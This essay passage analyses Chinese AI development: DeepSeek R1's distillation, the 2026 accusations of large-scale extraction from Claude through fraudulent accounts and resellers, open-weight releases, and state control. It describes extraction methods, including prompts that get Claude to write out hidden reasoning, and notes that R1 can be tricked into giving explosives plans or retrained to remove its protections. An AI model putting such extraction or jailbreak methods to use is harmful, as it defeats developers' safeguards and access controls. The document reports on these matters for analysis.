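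### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the model trained on its outputs the student. In the original form of the technique, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and all other words 2%. Training then minimises

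loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

summed over all possible next words. The student learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake and Oslo is not. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic normally sees only the word "Canberra" and has to train on that, which is why Lambert prefers to call the practice training on synthetic data.

Text alone can still teach a student a great deal. DeepSeek's six distilled models learned from only about 4 billion tokens of text. (Epoch AI writes that these students had access to the full probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only ordinary training on examples.)

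| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

None of these distilled models outscored R1, and the smallest did far worse on the harder tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad range of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse elsewhere.

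A student can still surpass its teacher if the developer trains it on the teacher's best work. R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. With 64 attempts, it gets at least one correct answer for 90.0% of them. A developer who knows the answers can discard the wrong attempts and train the student on correct solutions to problems that the teacher usually fails. Lambert cites Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was at one time ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus.

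Reinforcement learning can improve the student further, but it must use the student's own attempts rather than another model's answers. According to Interconnects, producing these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore buy a good starting point but still needs chips for the training that could make its model better than the teacher.

### Whether DeepSeek distilled R1 from OpenAI's models

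Within days of R1's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. According to Lambert, OpenAI specifically accused DeepSeek of using tricks to extract the chains of reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers.

Ball thought there was a strong chance that DeepSeek had trained V3 on OpenAI outputs, because V3's responses often identified it as an OpenAI model, which anyone could check. But by 2024 the web was full of text copied from ChatGPT, and a model trained on that text could produce the same responses without anyone intending it.

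DeepSeek's researchers answered during peer review, telling the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo and colleagues, adds that V3-Base learned only from web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

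The paper also describes an experiment meant to rule out contamination from o1. DeepSeek gave about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Text from o1 cannot explain these gains, though GPT-4 text might have helped, because it was already common on the web.

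Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the base model matters because reinforcement learning works by moving the right answer to the top when it is already among the model's top 15 or so guesses. V3-Base made good guesses, perhaps partly because of other companies' text.

Sun found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure the denial was true, but that other laboratories' results with the recipe suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

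On this evidence, DeepSeek probably did not need o1's hidden reasoning to make R1, and nobody has published proof that DeepSeek used it. Deliberate distillation is harder to rule out for R1's more ordinary skills than for the reasoning that made it famous. DeepSeek took some of the non-reasoning examples in R1's third round of training from V3's training data.

### The accusations of 2026

The accusations became more detailed in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 such accounts at once.

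| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe rewrites |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is one way to get worked solutions from a model whose own reasoning is hidden. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers through data attached to the accounts' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

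This is the most specific evidence any accuser has published, though outsiders cannot check it without the logs. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. The post gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges and does not mention R1.

OpenAI also complained that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits to collect outputs, according to Just Security. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that a State Department cable then named the three companies that Anthropic had accused.

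The broadest accusation came in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports.

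The agencies name 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they show little of their evidence. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The list may be right about later versions of R1 and V3, but it cannot explain the R1 of January 2025. It also omits o1, the model R1 had supposedly copied.

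The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at o1-preview's price of $60 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would have cost only $240,000. The main saving from distillation would be the research that DeepSeek did not have to do.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That could noticeably improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for one stage of its own. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but at the same rate it comes to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion DeepSeek used to make its distilled models. The quantity alone therefore doesn't show whether distillation mattered to DeepSeek. A stronger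 reason to doubt that it did is that some of DeepSeek's exchanges were for grading answers or for political censorship.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that distilled data gives a model a useful start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. The importance of distillation probably differs between companies. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges look like a central part of its work on coding, while nothing published about DeepSeek shows distillation close to that scale.

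### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Distillation matters most to a developer that has far less compute than its rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI asks whether such developers can make up the difference by inventing better methods, reproducing other people's or distilling. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

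Epoch AI doubts that Chinese laboratories can invent their way past the leading developers. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of chips may push researchers to take risks on unusual methods, but Epoch AI thinks this is probably not enough to offset the leaders' advantages.

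A follower can reproduce a leader's work quickly. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team's program scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and it may have needed only half the compute. But the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too. After learning a method, a follower still has to train its own model, which may take three months, while the leaders keep improving.

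Distillation is more one-sided, because the leaders have the best teacher models and the followers gain most from them. The small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 suggest that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. These estimates differ so much that relying on a single test is risky. Across many tests, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens, and distillation was only one of several reasons. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

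The lag formula used earlier for export controls gives an idea of what this is worth. With a tenfold gap and equal growth in compute on both sides, the lag was 10.5 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, the effective gap falls to 3.3, and

lag = log 3.3 ÷ log 13.8 = 0.46 years, or 5.5 months

This is close to the lags measured in 2026, but the match is not proof, because the factor of three is only one reading of "several" and other combinations would fit too. It does show that distillation could matter a good deal without being the main source of Chinese progress.

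### Whether China is only a fast follower

R1's arrival is weak evidence on whether Chinese laboratories copy or invent. Anyone who believed in 2024 that these laboratories were imitators could take it as confirmation, because a fast follower of the kind Gwern described would have produced such a model. But an inventive laboratory with fewer chips might also have matched o1 four months after OpenAI showed it.

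A capability that appeared first in a Chinese model, and that American developers then had to reproduce, would be much stronger evidence of invention. The nearest candidate is Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 in Arena's ranking for building web pages in July 2026. But American models could already build web pages, and K3 led because voters preferred its pages slightly more often. DeepSeek's 8-bit training of a very large model was a first, but it was a new training method rather than a new capability. An open-weight model as good as o1 was also new, but it only gave more people access to a level of capability that already existed.

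No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index, though the index could miss a narrow skill that appeared first in China. Apart from that possible exception, the fast-follower view has been a good description of Chinese models' capabilities.

The view that Chinese laboratories copy rather than invent has held up less well on research. Gwern's first test was where the result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from, six months on. In May 2025 that result was training for reasoning. OpenAI had shown that it worked, but most researchers were imitating DeepSeek's paper. The second test was whether the best AI data centre was in China after a year, and it almost certainly was not. The US has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites.

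Gwern's third question was whether people would be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks after eighteen months. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. American models were still better at the most complex tasks.

A shortage of chips may explain why Chinese laboratories have not been the first to make major advances. The modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with more compute, and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI and Google, which have more compute than almost anyone. If China had as many chips as the US and still produced no new capabilities, there would be a much stronger case that it is a nation of imitators.

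### Copying and the American lead

Anthropic argues that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models" and so do not show that export controls have failed. If this is right, it supports the assumption that Chinese laboratories imitate, but it also weakens the case for a long American lead. Aschenbrenner estimated that America's secret algorithms were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. If a competitor can get much of that benefit by buying answers from the finished model, keeping the algorithms secret protects the American lead less than he thought.

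American companies can try to stop the copying, but Lambert thinks blocking it completely is almost impossible and much harder than controlling chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a complete block would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories, since large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Laboratories can also train on the outputs of open-weight models without any American company's permission, and Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that the best of these models are now strong enough for this purpose. Z.ai's delay is some evidence that blocking hurts, but Z.ai was also short of chips.

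The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the best model at all, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But a company that does this gives up income it needs for its next model, and Lambert does not expect any leading laboratory to stop selling API access.

A laboratory that copies a model still has to wait for its release, collect its answers and train on them, which takes months. Distillation therefore leaves the US with a lead of at least a few months, but Aschenbrenner's hope of slowing down at dangerous moments depended on a lead of about two years.

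## Whether Chinese AI is developed in secret

DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, so outsiders could examine how much the company had copied. The secrecy assumption is that developers near the frontier, including Chinese ones, keep their weights and methods to themselves. R1's release was unusual at the time, but within a year most leading Chinese companies were releasing models the same way. DeepSeek still withheld a lot, and since mid-2026 the Chinese government has been working out how much openness to allow.

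### What DeepSeek disclosed and withheld

A developer can be open about some things and secretive about others, so R1 and o1 each need several grades.

| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open: free to download, change and sell | Closed |
| Method | Mostly open: training steps, rewards and settings | Mostly closed: little beyond the use of reinforcement learning |
| Training data | Mostly closed: amounts, types and a few samples | Closed, apart from general types |
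| Hardware | Partly open: chips and hours for the final runs | Closed |
| Outside inspection | Open to anyone after release | Partly open: selected testers before release, then customers, who could not see the full reasoning |

DeepSeek had less reason to publish its method than its weights, because customers can run the model without knowing the method. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* includes the reward formulas, the learning rate and other settings, and the wording of a prompt that had V3 grade answers. It also describes approaches that failed, such as the tree search. Other researchers could use these details immediately, as the group in Hong Kong did.

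DeepSeek was far less open about its data. The paper divides the roughly 800,000 examples from the third round of training into about 395,000 on mathematics, 211,000 on code, 178,000 on general subjects and 20,000 on science and logic. It prints one sample each for mathematics, code and general requests, and DeepSeek did not publish the rest. For V3-Base, the paper gives little more than the types of source and the main languages, Chinese and English. Publishing the training data would have done much to settle whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's answers.

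DeepSeek's hardware figures cover the final runs, and it published those for R1 eight months after the release. It has not said how many chips it owns, so SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources for its estimate. DeepSeek named some methods that failed but did not give the number or full cost of its failed runs.

China's total compute is just as unclear. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* noted in July 2026 that nobody has a confident estimate of it. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not which chips are inside or how busy they are.

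Because the weights are public, anyone can test R1 without DeepSeek's permission, and the US government did. OpenAI gave outsiders less access to o1 but let some of them test it before release. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In the revised paper, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that anyone can retrain it to remove its protections. They rate its safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's, and better with an added filter. People who run the weights themselves have to add their own filter.

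The assumption of secrecy is wrong about both R1's weights and its methods. It fits OpenAI's handling of o1 much better. A weaker version still holds for China, because DeepSeek did not disclose its data, its total stock of chips or most details of its failed runs, and outsiders cannot use its paper to check what contact it had with officials.

Open releases also provide no evidence about unannounced models. A ChinaTalk writer points out that China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years and built hidden cities for its defence industry. A model would be easier to hide than a factory, but the people working on it would be harder to hide because China has few leading AI researchers and most of them know one another.

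### Why Chinese companies publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the company's openness in a July 2024 interview. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He also argued that publishing earns a company respect and attracts talent, because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and he thought DeepSeek lost very little by publishing. This policy is sensible for a company that pays junior researchers much less than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

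Analysts tend to give more commercial reasons for releasing the weights, the most important being the shortage of chips. A company that keeps its weights private has to run every request on its own machines, and DeepSeek had to turn users away within days of R1's release. With open weights, cloud providers and customers supply the chips. DeepSeek earns nothing from those users, but it could not have served many of them anyway.

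Another reason to release model weights is to gain users' trust. A foreign bank that refuses to send its documents to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists this as an advantage of Chinese models over closed American ones, along with lower prices and the freedom to modify them. Releasing the weights has only partly won that trust. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that Western organisations often look for non-Chinese models for commercial use. Yet the American company Deep Cogito made Cogito v2.1, then the leading US open-weight model, by further training DeepSeek's V3.

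Giving a model away is most profitable for a company that sells something people need to use it. Nvidia profits from free models because they run on its chips, and Alibaba rents out cloud computing. One of the ChinaTalk writers notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no such product to sell. The writer thinks their chief executives sincerely believe in open source, but the companies still have to pay for research. DeepSeek could afford to ignore this problem in January 2025 because a hedge fund funded it.

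### The open models that followed R1

Forecasters who expected Chinese AI development to be secretive in 2024 were less wrong about that year than they now seem. Hugging Face describes the Chinese industry before R1 as largely closed. Open models existed, but mainly for researchers and for special cases such as work with private data.

Several Chinese companies released open models in 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July under a version of the MIT licence that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 the same month and MiniMax released M2 in October, both under the MIT licence. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* counts nearly every notable Chinese model of that year as open. The releases continued in 2026 with Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in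 October.

People outside China took up these models in large numbers. R1 became the most liked model in Hugging Face's history. By January 2026, Chinese models less than a year old had more downloads than models of the same age from any other country, including the US. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download the same file many times and another may serve thousands of people from a single copy.

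It is harder to establish how much of this R1 caused. Alibaba had already made its Qwen weights public before R1, and DeepSeek used them to make some of its distilled models. Baidu changed most clearly. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for closed models in 2024, and the company released nothing on Hugging Face that year. In 2025 it released more than 100 models and other items there. Tencent and ByteDance increased their releases eight- to ninefold, and Moonshot also went from mostly closed to open.

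Hugging Face dates the shift to between February and July 2025, which is consistent with DeepSeek having prompted it. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example, in private as well as in public. ChinaTalk also reports that the laboratories have become "much less secretive" while promoting their models, with engineers discussing their work in blog posts and online comments.

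Competition is another explanation. Once R1 was free, a company with a slightly worse closed model had little left to sell, so it would have had to respond even if it didn't admire DeepSeek. R1 probably made releasing models openly the norm, when only a few companies had done it before. If so, people later took R1 as evidence of an openness that it had partly created.

### Signs of closing

The first signs of tighter control came within weeks of R1. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports to keep them from traveling abroad freely. By July 2026, a Straits Times headline described an expansion of China's travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms. These limits suggest that researchers at these companies know valuable things the companies haven't published.

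Some companies also keep their best models closed. Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, as an online service without publishing the weights. This is an exception to the pattern, because only the release of a developer's best current models counts against the secrecy assumption. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have repeatedly released theirs. Alibaba has published many good models but not always its best, and ChinaTalk noted in July 2026 that other Chinese developers had begun to close theirs to make money.

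The government became involved that summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings at which the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Reuters cites three unnamed people, two of whom said the limits might apply only to future models.

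Two of these people said Chinese authorities were worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its Mythos and Fable models, so both governments were treating such models as a security matter.

In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-level system. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and developers would have to withhold the most sensitive models from the public or restrict them to China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, though the experts were not making policy.

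The proposal the government published on 16 October was milder for open models. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Technology already public through open source or academic papers is exempt. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry's explanation that open-source releases would get automatic licences, in effect letting companies export as soon as they report.

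*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the proposed thresholds for large models, as described by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability in the world's top ten. V3 used about a thirtieth of that compute and has a third of that many parameters. But R1 roughly matched o1, which would probably have placed it in the top ten in January 2025, so DeepSeek would probably have needed a licence to release it under these rules. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

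As exceptions to the automatic licence, China would ban the export of models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. This could give developers another reason to say little about their training text.

The draft rules also treat open and closed models differently. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that a company needs no licence to let foreign customers use a model through a website or app, however strong the model is, because this doesn't count as exporting technology. A company that publishes the weights would need one. The difference hardly matters as long as the government grants licences automatically. If it stopped, companies would have less reason to resist the change, because they could still earn money abroad from closed models.

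None of this yet amounts to a safety review before release. China's older registration rules for AI models were about influence on public opinion, and ChinaTalk saw no sign that officials had checked Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 for dangerous abilities before they came out. But companies talk regularly and informally with regulators, who could object without outsiders knowing.

Exporters have had to register before export since 16 October, and must do so until the final list takes effect. MOFCOM asks mainly for the exporter and recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Test results are not among the main items, so this looks more like record-keeping than an examination of the model. But on 22 October the CCTV-affiliated account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which implies that the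 government believes it can grant or refuse permission to publish abroad.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights that month suggests that the government was not trying very hard to stop releases. GLM-5.3 had the strongest measured hacking ability of any Chinese model at the time. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports the release alongside draft export controls on technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion piece in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but can do so when it wants.

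### Whether openness would last at parity

Most scenarios about an AI race between the US and China are set when AI is much stronger than R1 and the two countries are nearly tied. Evidence from 2025 is useful for these scenarios only if Chinese companies would still behave as they did that year.

Suppose there are two kinds of company. A committed company publishes its models whether it is ahead or behind, and an opportunist publishes only while it is behind. Before R1, an observer thinks DeepSeek is equally likely to be either. (The numbers here are invented.) A committed company would publish a model like R1 with a probability of 95%, and an opportunist with a probability of 90%, since both have good reasons to. R1's release then raises the probability that DeepSeek is committed from 50% to just 51%. If DeepSeek later caught up with its competitors, the probability of publishing might be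 90% for a committed company and 20% for an opportunist. A single open release at that point would raise the probability that DeepSeek is committed from 51% to 83%.

Ten more open releases from companies that are behind would not help much either, because the opportunist would make them too. The commercial reasons for openness also weaken as a company catches up, because a leader would be giving away the best product on the market rather than something slightly worse than what its American competitors already sell. A company that benefits when other people's secrets get out can also more easily accept Liang's argument that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage.

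The government's interests change as well. A free model that can break into computer systems is available to criminals and to China's opponents, and Chinese state companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity. One ChinaTalk writer argues that the benefits of openness to the state, such as a better reputation abroad, are spread thinly, while the harm falls on influential security agencies. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites policy analysts who likewise warn that rules may change soon because models such as GLM-5.2 are nearing the frontier.

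ChinaTalk's staff wrote three scenarios for a hypothetical Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In the first, the developer publishes it as usual. In the second, ministries get it first, then trusted companies, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. In the third, the state keeps the real model for itself. The scenarios are conjecture, and four staff members' personal guesses at the chance of the third were 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. They follow the same companies every day but disagree this much because there is no known case like it so far.

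Kimi K3 came closest to forcing a choice between openness and security. Moonshot published its weights when it was only four or five months behind the best American models on general ability, and one of the four writers raised the odds of continued openness as a result. But K3 was far behind those models at writing working attacks, so no one had to make that choice. American models have since moved further ahead, which delays it.

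China's leadership has not committed itself to openness. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for the country to "encourage open source and openness", and many observers took this to mean that the matter was decided. Webster points out that the next of Xi's four recommendations was to keep AI secure and controllable. Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster thinks they have not decided how to balance the two on open source.

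Those who expect openness to last reply that companies now have much to lose by closing their models. Foreign start-ups and research groups that have built products on Chinese weights might leave if the next version were closed, and so might researchers who joined a company because it publishes. Hugging Face thinks that leading Chinese companies now see openness as part of their long-term strategy, and a founder of Z.ai restated support for it in a 2026 memo. Companies also seem able to defend openness. Two lawyers who took part in consultations on the October draft told the CCTV-affiliated account that the published version reflects many of the concerns companies had raised.

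These drawbacks are real, but American companies faced similar ones. OpenAI and Google used to publish much more of their research, and their staff valued this, but both became secretive once the research was worth enough money. Chinese companies could gradually do the same by offering their newest model only as a paid service and publishing last year's. Alibaba already does something close to this.

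R1's release is compatible with a scenario in which Chinese laboratories work in secret on very powerful AI. But anyone who proposes this scenario has to explain how the laboratories moved from their present openness to secrecy. Moonshot and Z.ai release major models every few months, and outsiders would notice quickly if they stopped publishing the weights.

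## Whether the Chinese state directs frontier AI

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models' weights, the most likely reason would be a government order. The fourth assumption is that the Chinese state already directs the leading developers by setting their goals and supplying their main resources. No published evidence shows that it did either for DeepSeek before R1. Since then, the government has tightened its control over what AI companies may sell abroad and which chips they buy, and state-owned investors have acquired almost 5% of DeepSeek.

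### From permission to a national project

People who call an AI company state-directed can mean anything from a licensing rule to a Manhattan Project. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What the state does | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Lets companies work within rules and can stop them | Registration, censorship rules, blocked sales |
| Subsidy | Pays part of the costs | Grants, tax relief, cheap loans or compute |
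| Favoured access | Gives chosen companies what their rivals can't get | Contracts, data, scarce chips, meetings with leaders |
| Command | Tells a company what to build, or with what | Choices that make no commercial sense |
| National project | Pools the chips and researchers of several companies (centralization) | Rivals stop releasing competing models |

The assumption that the Chinese state directs frontier AI holds only if the state controls a company's goals and most of its money or chips. The degree of control can also vary by issue. For example, a state might dictate which chips a company buys without interfering in its research.

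Even a forceful veto counts as permission here. The Straits Times reports that after the US order of June 2026 against foreign use of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The order was a drastic use of state power, but it did not make Anthropic a government project.

### DeepSeek before R1

Until 2026 DeepSeek took no outside investment. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, writes that all its funding came from the balance sheet of High-Flyer, which Liang Wenfeng also founded. ChinaTalk calls this "no-strings-attached hedge fund money". High-Flyer had bought A100 chips before the export controls. The known facts about DeepSeek's funding and hardware suggest that the state did no more than permit its work.

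DeepSeek was not one of the companies, such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlyTek, that the science ministry had picked to lead national AI platforms. This is only weak evidence that the state did not direct DeepSeek, because the ministry named most of those companies between 2017 and 2019, years before DeepSeek existed. The government's treatment of High-Flyer, the fund that paid for DeepSeek's research, is better evidence. In early 2024 Chinese regulators tightened the rules on computer-driven share trading, which was the fund's business. A government using the fund to finance a secret AI programme would have had good reason to spare it.

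DeepSeek's independence from the state was not typical of Chinese AI companies. In March 2025 alone, Z.ai raised 1.8 billion yuan, about $250 million, from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

### Official attention in 2025

Liang became a public figure in China within weeks of R1. The table places the main events of that year on the scale and separates what officials or state media confirmed from what journalists reported.

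| Event in 2025 | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January: Liang attends a meeting with Premier Li Qiang | Favoured access | Confirmed by state media |
| 17 February: Liang attends a meeting with President Xi Jinping | Favoured access | Confirmed by state television |
| From February: local governments install R1 | Ordinary use | Confirmed by the governments |
| March: provincial officials screen DeepSeek's would-be investors | Permission | Reported by The Information |
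| After R1: officials urge DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips | Close to command | Reported by the Financial Times |
| July: the internet regulator summons Nvidia | Permission | Confirmed by the regulator |
| August: the regulator presses Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips | Command over chips | Reported |

Premier Li's meeting, held on the day DeepSeek released R1, was for experts and business people to comment on the government's annual work report. Officials presumably chose the guests earlier, when DeepSeek was known for V3, and R1 was finished by then in any case. Xi's meeting was for private entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Liang was not among the six business leaders listed as speakers in the official account. Banks and local officials take an invitation like this as a sign that a company is in favour, which can be worth a lot, but there is no public record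 of any instruction to DeepSeek.

Local governments rushed to use R1 in what looked like a campaign, but they could have done so without central direction. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI employees" built on DeepSeek's models to help with paperwork. R1's weights were free, so an office could install the model without a contract, and DeepSeek might earn nothing from it. Officials also had reason to be seen using a product that the country's leaders had just honoured.

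In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to R1. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. If the report is accurate, official pressure delayed the company by months. But that pressure was limited, because DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia for training when Huawei's chips did not work.

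Official pressure over Nvidia's H20 went further. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, made a security complaint about a suspected "kill switch" in the chip, according to ChinaTalk. On 12 August it summoned leading Chinese technology companies and pressed them to replace H20 orders with domestic chips. The companies had wanted the H20, so this is the clearest case of officials overriding the companies' judgement.

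Yet it fits badly with the idea of a race for a decisive weapon. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would want its laboratories to have every chip they could get. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in AI in order to depend less on American suppliers.

Chinese officials used their veto more in 2026. Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous for an AI agent in March 2025, moved to Singapore that summer and laid off most of its staff in Beijing and Wuhan. In April 2026, China's state planning agency still ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the company, The Straits Times reports. Officials also discussed limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

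The draft export rules of October would similarly prohibit exporting AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in a state newspaper. Such rules keep technology and companies in China, but they don't set a laboratory's research agenda.

### Who owns DeepSeek now

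DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June 2026. Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many people had expected the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead the investment. At a meeting in May, Liang had told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. The state's National AI Industry Investment Fund did take part, but its stake was just 0.28%, according to company records cited in 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

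State investors took a much larger part in the second round that autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* names some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan. State-owned investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, provided about 27% of it, compared with 2% in June.

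DeepSeek has not published the terms. Company records confirm who invested, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the company's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan. The size of the state's stake follows from these figures:

second round: 27% × 105.5 billion ÷ 615.5 billion = 4.6%

The 0.28% stake from June shrank to about 0.2% when DeepSeek issued new shares, so the total is a little under 5%. This is a low estimate, because state banks and other public bodies own more small stakes through investment funds.

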